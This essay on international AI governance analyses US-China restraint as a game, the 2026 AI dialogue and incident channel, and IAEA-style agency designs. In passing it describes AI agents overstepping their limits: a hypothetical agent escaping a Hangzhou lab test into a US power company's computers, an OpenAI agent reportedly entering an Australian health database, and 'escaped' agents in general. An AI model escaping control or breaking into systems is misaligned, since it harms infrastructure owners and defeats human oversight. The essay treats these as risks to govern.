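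The outcome they reach depends on trust. Let q be the probability the United States assigns to China showing restraint. For the United States, restraint is worth 3q − 10p(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 3q + 1 − 10p, so restraint is better when pq is greater than 0.1. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 20% needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will show restraint. At a risk of 12% it needs to be more than 83% confident, and at 5% no level of confidence is enough.

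Better scientific evidence about the danger can change p, and better inspection can change q, but a high value of one won't help if the other is close to zero. The less worried government also has a great deal of influence. If Washington puts the risk at 5%, it will race, and Beijing, expecting this, will race too, even if its own estimate is 50%.

Fear of losing the AI race makes restraint harder still. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Someone who believes this would give the side left behind a payoff well below 0. If that payoff were −5, a government that put the risk at 20% would need to be about 86% confident that its rival would show restraint, instead of 50%.

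The example omits several things. Real governments choose again every few months, so each can hold back a little, watch what the other does and respond. Inspectors who catch cheating early also reduce the reward for racing alone. The two sides are unequal, and the one with a fifth of the other's computing power may value a freeze differently. Companies also have their own interests, which a single payoff per country does not capture.

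In the example, the chance of disaster is also no higher with two racers than with one. If a second racer raised that chance by more than ten percentage points, staying out would be better even if the rival raced.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and neither side announced a second round before Joe Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful but easy to make, since neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

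The talks resumed under Donald Trump. He and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) described AI talks as a significant outcome of that summit. That month, Bessent said he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials are unlikely to have welcomed this, since they object to a few countries writing the rules.

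On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and they discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted this round of trade consultations as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Diplomats and White House security staff had run the Geneva talks, whereas the 2026 talks covered AI safety along with tariffs.

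Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's term for all AI, and said both leaders had adopted the term. China's foreign ministry still called it the AI dialogue.

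It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, would not say when it would be held or whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the department in charge (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, 2026). A month later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). In a 24 November commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) was still asking what the two sides should discuss next. By early December neither government appears to have announced a session or named anyone to lead one. They may think the lower-level contacts met the deadline.

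Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

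That would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and the word "involved" could arguably cover an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent described an agreement in those terms, so the article may be loosely describing the military understanding.

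Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December, and Rubio expects AI to come up there. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so as host it is unlikely to want much from that discussion.

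### What would set off an alert

Nobody outside the two governments knows what would oblige either to use the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compared the idea to the Cold War "red telephone" but said it was unclear which kinds of incident it would cover and what form notice would take. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported much the same seven weeks later.

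| Question | Public answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one involving a country's own models, according to Bessent; no definition |
| How soon must a government report it? | Swiftly, according to Bessent; no deadline |
| Who answers? | No office or official named |
| What must the other side do next? | Nothing stated |
| What happens to a government that stays silent? | Nothing stated |

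The two sides may also have different incidents in mind. Before the summit, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks (Reuters, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026), and it proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, focuses more on models that escape control. It suggests that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and the consequences of failing to report. These are sensible requests, but they come from a commentator, and a ministry would find them harder to accept.

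The definition matters because a technical failure in one country could look like an attack to the other. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns of this risk if the two countries lack shared criteria. Suppose an agent in a Hangzhou laboratory escapes from a test and gets into the computers of an American power company. American analysts would see an intrusion from China against critical infrastructure. A call within the hour, with enough technical detail to help stop the agent, could prevent retaliation.

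A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. The other side would then want evidence, such as the agent's logs, but the laboratory's owner would be reluctant to hand over anything that showed how the model worked.

### The case for a deal between the two first

The United States and China could agree faster than 190 governments could, and a deal between them could cover about nine-tenths of the largest AI computers. It would also avoid the American objection to global governance, because each country would keep making its own laws and neither would have to obey an international agency. Michael Kratsios says the United States is committed to "diplomacy and dialogue" on the subject.

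Rival powers have cooperated to reduce shared risks before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1967, after settling the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, they submitted identical drafts to a wider conference in Geneva, where other countries won changes, including a stronger promise of disarmament.

A first deal on AI could be quite small. It might define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it and forbid AI-directed attacks on hospitals. Abiri wants the next round to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has also put pre-release checks on the American agenda, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each government could impose such checks on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors. Kyle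 Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

In the game, small deals that both sides keep would raise q, but slowly. A government that reported a minor accident honestly might still hide a major breakthrough.

### The case against

A deal between the United States and China alone would give other countries little protection. The Australian government would have learned nothing through a US-China channel when an OpenAI agent got into the Australian health database. The two governments, which have most of the computing power, might also agree on rules that suit their own developers and present other countries with the finished rules. China, at least, says it does not want this. When asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should remain the main channel,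 according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026).

The arrangement is also fragile. It depends heavily on Trump and Xi, one of whom told the other in Shenzhen that while they were in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and American politics as threats to the relationship. Because the AI talks grew out of the trade talks, a trade dispute over something like soybeans could interrupt them.

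A hotline is most useful during a crisis, but Chinese leaders have sometimes refused calls at such times. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing also suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

These are good reasons to keep an alert channel separate from trade and to staff it with technical people who know one another, but they are weaker reasons to have no deal at all. The channel requires very little from either government, and it does not hurt other countries as long as they keep working on their own reporting system. A bilateral limit on development would require much more trust than the two governments have shown, and the American side does not appear to want one.

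### What other countries could do without them

Countries other than the United States and China have leverage mainly because they buy AI, make essential parts of the chips, and in some cases host the data centres.

Market access is the easiest form of leverage to use, and the EU already uses it. A company that has tested a model for European regulators can give the results to Japan or Canada with almost no extra work, so testing for one large market can improve the evidence available to several governments. But this leverage doesn't apply to research models that a company never sells, and it works poorly against a Chinese developer that gives away its open-weight models and earns little in Europe. European regulators would have to act against the European cloud companies that host those models.

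Chips seem to offer more leverage. The lithography firm ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three makers of fast memory are South Korean, so these three governments could together stop the production of frontier chips. They have already used part of this power against China. The Netherlands has kept the most advanced lithography machines from Chinese buyers since 2019, largely because the United States urged it to.

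Using their position in the chip supply chain against the United States would be far more dangerous for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and the Dutch chipmaking machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where they are sold. A chip registry is a more realistic use of that position, and Taiwan and South Korea could start one before either superpower had agreed to any limit on training.

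Host countries have similar but weaker leverage. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call for Control, has agreed to host a very large data-centre campus for American companies. It could require those companies to report incidents as a condition of receiving electricity. A developer might go elsewhere, but few sites have as much electricity and available funding, and the UAE also wants the chips, so both sides would lose something if the developer left.

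### Treaties that began without major powers

Countries can also write rules without the major powers and hope those powers join later. This approach has had mixed results in earlier treaties.

| Treaty | Major powers outside at the start | Effect on members | Effect on the powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | China, France | Nearly all members without nuclear weapons have stayed without them | Both joined in 1992 |
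| Anti-personnel mine ban (1997) | United States, Russia, China | Destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines | The United States used almost none for decades; Russia has laid very large numbers in Ukraine |
| International Criminal Court (1998) | United States, Russia, China | Some suspects have faced trial | The United States has sanctioned court officials; Russia has ignored a warrant for Vladimir Putin |
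| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | All nine nuclear-armed states | Members promised not to acquire weapons they did not have | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

The ban on anti-personnel mines is the most encouraging case of a treaty that began without any of the three largest military powers. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The treaty made the weapon disreputable, and trade in it nearly disappeared. But the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty doesn't fully explain American restraint. The United States also made an exception in 2024, when it agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was under pressure from Russian troops.

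China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a government can accept rules it once denounced as discriminatory, though China joined only 22 years after the treaty entered into force. The United States and the Soviet Union had been parties from the beginning, so China was joining a system that already bound its main rivals. An AI treaty without either leading power would offer a latecomer much less.

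If only middle powers signed an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, it would probably resemble the nuclear weapons ban, expressing strong opposition but binding only countries that were not building the technology. Shared tests and incident reports have better prospects because they are useful to members from the start. Canada and Kenya can warn each other about a faulty model whether or not the United States takes part.

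### Signs that either power was moving

Supportive statements about human control are weak evidence that the United States and China would take part, since both governments have made them for years while their companies kept racing. New chip restrictions are also weak evidence that they would refuse, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 while competing almost everywhere else.

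A published definition of an incident, with a deadline and a named office, would be stronger evidence that the United States is willing to take part than another summit would. So would an offer to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation run tests jointly with a Chinese institute. An offer to relax some chip restrictions in return for inspection would be the strongest sign, because Washington would then be treating the chips as something to bargain with as well as a lead to protect. American officials could show a smaller shift at the G20 by letting Britain's proposals on independent checks stay in a text.

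The main sign of whether China would take part is what its government requires of its own laboratories. A law requiring companies to report accidents with unreleased models would close a large gap in China's rules and provide information to share through the channel. Beijing could also invite foreign testers to examine a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, or say publicly which forms of verification it would accept. A rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would be especially persuasive, since it would reduce China's influence abroad.

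The first real alert would be better evidence than any of these, especially if a government used the channel to report an embarrassing failure that the other side had not discovered.

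## Whether an agency would be effective and accountable

Even if the United States and China joined an AI agency, it might work too slowly, defer to the companies it was meant to check, or do whatever its strongest members wanted. Older international bodies have faced all these problems. Their records are the best available evidence, although none of them has dealt with a technology much like AI.

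### The IAEA in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the United Nations in 1953, and governments founded the IAEA in 1957. At first it inspected only the materials and plants that states chose to place under its supervision. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons had to declare all their nuclear material for inspection.

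IAEA inspections missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme because Iraq's agreement largely confined inspectors to set points in declared facilities. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a 2010 report from Brookhaven National Laboratory, Iraq carried out some of the weapons work in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, backed by sanctions. By its own count, the IAEA carried out more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites in six years. By then it had uncovered the programme and seen its components destroyed, removed or made harmless. An AI agency could not reasonably expect to have that much power over a member.

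The IAEA's ordinary powers grew more slowly. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request more information and visit undeclared places. Joining is voluntary, and 138 states had put the protocol into effect by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Inspectors did better in North Korea, where they found soon after starting work in 1992 that the country's declared plutonium didn't match its nuclear waste. This suggested that it had more plutonium than it had declared. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea then refused access to two sites, the agency's board reported it to the Security Council, and the Council called on it to comply. North Korea never fully complied. In December 2002 it cut the agency's seals and ordered the inspectors out, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.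 The inspectors had given more than ten years' warning, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

An exile group, rather than the IAEA, revealed two hidden nuclear plants in Iran in August 2002, according to USIP's *Iran and the IAEA*. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, which inspectors should normally verify every month. By November 2026, they had been unable to do so for almost a year and a half. Iran says monitoring can't resume under the threat of further American attacks.

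Belfield argues that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable, though some critics call it a failure. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them within about a decade. Alliances and cost explain part of the difference, so it can't all be credited to inspections. The IAEA's record suggests that an AI agency could check declared data centres fairly well, would need tips and intelligence to find hidden ones, and would depend on governments to act on what it found.

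### Chemical weapons, aviation and climate

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 paper, ranks the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the IAEA as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspectors. The OPCW began work in 1997. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes in total, including those of the United States and Russia.

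Undeclared weapons were again the weak point. Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. The OPCW's record shows that great powers will sometimes admit inspectors, though by the 1990s most armies had little use for the weapons they were giving up.

ICAO's record is more encouraging. A passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell roughly fortyfold between the 1970s and about 2020, and ICAO shares the credit with manufacturers, accident investigators and national regulators. Its standards and audits show that an agency can raise safety without policing companies itself. But airlines have a strong reason to cooperate because they need other countries' permission to land, while an AI developer can reach customers in most countries without permission.

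The IPCC, founded in 1988, published its first assessment in 1990, which gave governments a common account of the science before they agreed the climate convention in 1992. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have still risen by more than 60% since 1990. Shared science helped states negotiate, but it did not make them cut emissions. Climate scientists also publish most of their evidence, which gives the IPCC an advantage that an AI panel lacks.

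### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison note that AI has countless civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that no event has yet united governments over its risks as Hiroshima did over the bomb. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what not to copy.

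Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. According to one study in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By that reasoning, China is unlikely to join an AI agency that would preserve the American lead.

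IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a state's accounts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper, argues that there is no equivalent way to measure AI capabilities, so copying the IAEA would transfer "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell from the count whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

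In July 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of "AI governance", because nobody could lump together what happens in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage it. He preferred common criteria and working with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees. His approach would rule out a world regulator, but it is close to what the more modest agency designs propose.

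### Too slow for the technology

Mayhew (2023) finds that the IAEA's safeguards have developed largely in reaction to events. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol. If AI training became six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 47,000-fold over six years. ICAO can also be slow. Its standard for tracking aircraft every 15 minutes did not apply until November 2018, more than four years after a Malaysian airliner vanished in March 2014.

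Agencies can act much faster when they don't need a new rule. In 2013, OPCW inspectors reached Damascus four days after the organization's executive council approved the plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. An AI treaty could therefore define the duties and leave numerical limits to a technical board. At ICAO, a new standard takes effect unless a majority of members object, so a few hesitant governments can't delay it. An AI agency could update its compute thresholds and tests the same way, perhaps every three months.

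Allowing technical changes to take effect without a vote by members' legislatures would make the agency faster but less accountable. It wouldn't help if members disagreed about whether a model was dangerous.

### Captured by the companies

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. This is a serious danger for AI because the people who know a frontier model best usually work for its developer. The American aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

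An agency would be less dependent on companies if it ran its own tests and had its own computers. Governments could fund it directly so it didn't rely on fees or gifts from developers, and staff who left could face a waiting period before joining a developer. The agency could also publish every case in which its testers and a company disagreed, leaving out only dangerous details.

The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years of service, which keeps them from becoming entrenched but also means the organization loses experienced people. A similar limit at an AI agency might send its best testers straight to AI companies. Good pay and long careers, combined with a waiting period before staff can join those companies, would probably work better.

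### Great powers and vetoes

The five permanent members of the Security Council may keep nuclear weapons under a treaty that forbids them to most other countries. Their veto also lets them shield themselves or their allies from sanctions, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a 2026 paper, notes. Russia shielded Syria's government in 2017 by blocking the renewal of an investigation that had blamed the government for a sarin attack.

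A great power can get its way in an international agency without a veto. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

Voting rules can reduce the problem. The IAEA's board decides by vote, and DW reported that its 2025 finding against Iran passed despite opposition from Russia and China. After Russia's veto on Syria, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. Under the chemical weapons treaty, if one member demands a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. No member has made such a demand, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would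 comply.

That rule would prevent the United States or China from blocking an AI agency's inspection on its own, but it might also keep them from joining. A more acceptable compromise would let the agency publish its findings by majority vote and leave punishment to governments, which is roughly how the IAEA works.

### A dangerous concentration of power

Both companies and governments would have reason to seek control of an agency that could decide who may train a frontier model. A government that controlled it could hold back rivals or learn their secrets. During the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN's special commission in Iraq, which was separate from the IAEA's team, to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. This damaged trust in inspectors who were doing honest work.

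Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies and two governments, and that an agency would restrain them. This is a fair reply if the agency does restrain them, but an agency they dominated would add to their power.

The risk depends heavily on the agency's design. An agency with a monopoly on advanced AI would need extraordinary safeguards. One that only inspects could test models on the developer's premises and keep no copies. A separate board could decide how to act on the results, with a right of appeal, and the agency's powers could expire unless members renewed them. Each of these limits would make it harder to stop a dangerous training run quickly, so members would have to weigh that danger against the danger of the agency misusing its power.

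### Unaccountable to citizens

The American objection that voters can't remove the head of an international agency applies to all four existing bodies. These bodies usually answer that elected governments appoint their board members. But that still leaves voters several steps removed from the agency's head, and some governments are not elected.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a more direct role for the public. The process would start with a worldwide consultation through chatbots such as ChatGPT, and this could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lot and hear evidence before making recommendations, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify,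 amend or replace the draft. She considers the UN its natural convener.

Fortune (2023) had already published a similar proposal for a global assembly on AI, modeled on a European conference with four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. Landemore adds evidence that companies can reach people on a large scale. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, and an Anthropic AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in 2025.

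Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers reflect a narrow range of values. The first stage would also leave control of the consultation with the companies that an agency is supposed to check. Weinberg (2026), of Carnegie California, doubts that democratic institutions are yet able to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

National experience suggests that an assembly's effect depends mostly on what happens afterward. Ireland's assembly recommended loosening the ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018. In France, 150 citizens drew up climate proposals in 2020, and the government and parliament weakened many of them. No referendum would follow a global assembly. Landemore compares the authority of its text to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce.

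An assembly could tell an agency what people want but could not hold it to account. The agency's founding treaty could partly remedy this by requiring its board to respond publicly to each of the assembly's recommendations within a set period, such as six months. Member states could also require their representatives to explain their votes to national parliaments.

### Several bodies instead of one

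Governments could divide the work among several institutions. Researchers call this a "regime complex", which Hatz defines as a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. AI already has something like one, made up of the UN panel and dialogue, the network of safety institutes, WAICO, the EU's rules and the US-China incident channel. Nuclear policy has one too, since exporters' groups and regional bodies work alongside the IAEA.

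| | Single agency | Overlapping bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to set up; quick in an emergency if it has the authority | Small groups can start now; warnings may get lost between them |
| Coverage | Could bind all its members to the same rules, but holdouts leave large gaps | Reaches states that would never join the same body; some risks may belong to nobody |
| Cost | One staff and one set of laboratories | Duplicated work, and many meetings for small governments |
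| Choosing the weakest forum | Harder, except by staying out | Easy, unless the bodies share minimum standards |

The most serious problem is that governments could choose the international body that asks least of them. A government that disliked the safety institutes' tests could join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), take part in its training programmes and say that it was cooperating on AI. Governments sometimes choose the body with stronger rules, however. In 2016 they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which had stronger rules than the climate convention.

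Cost is a weaker argument for either side. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year and the OPCW's is roughly €80 million, both small compared with what a leading AI company spends. An agency would find it harder to recruit people who can test frontier models than to raise money.

Whether one body or several would work best probably depends on the task. Overlap is useful in testing, because several laboratories testing the same model may catch one another's mistakes. Officials responding to an escaped AI agent, however, need a single point of contact. A shared incident office would provide one while leaving the bodies separate, and their members would not have to agree on anything else.

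### What a small trial could show

Governments can use trials to help settle these questions. Before they finished the chemical weapons treaty, several held trial inspections at chemical plants to see whether inspectors could do their job without taking trade secrets. A few states could similarly set up a trial AI agency, with perhaps 50 staff and a two-year limit, to receive incident reports and run joint tests.

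The organisers should set the measures of success in advance. They could stage mock incidents without telling the duty staff and time how long a warning takes to reach each member. A few hours would be a large improvement on Australia's three-month wait. The agency could also test models that their developers have already assessed, to see whether it finds anything the developers missed.

The agency's independence would be harder to measure. Two signs would be whether it published a finding that embarrassed a company based in a country that funded it, and how many of its testers left to work for companies they had tested. The trial should include at least one government with a frontier developer, such as Britain or France, because almost any agency could appear to succeed if its members had nothing to hide.

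Even a successful trial couldn't show that the United States or China would accept an unwelcome inspection. North Korea, for example, cooperated with the IAEA until inspectors asked to see two key sites, and then refused them access.
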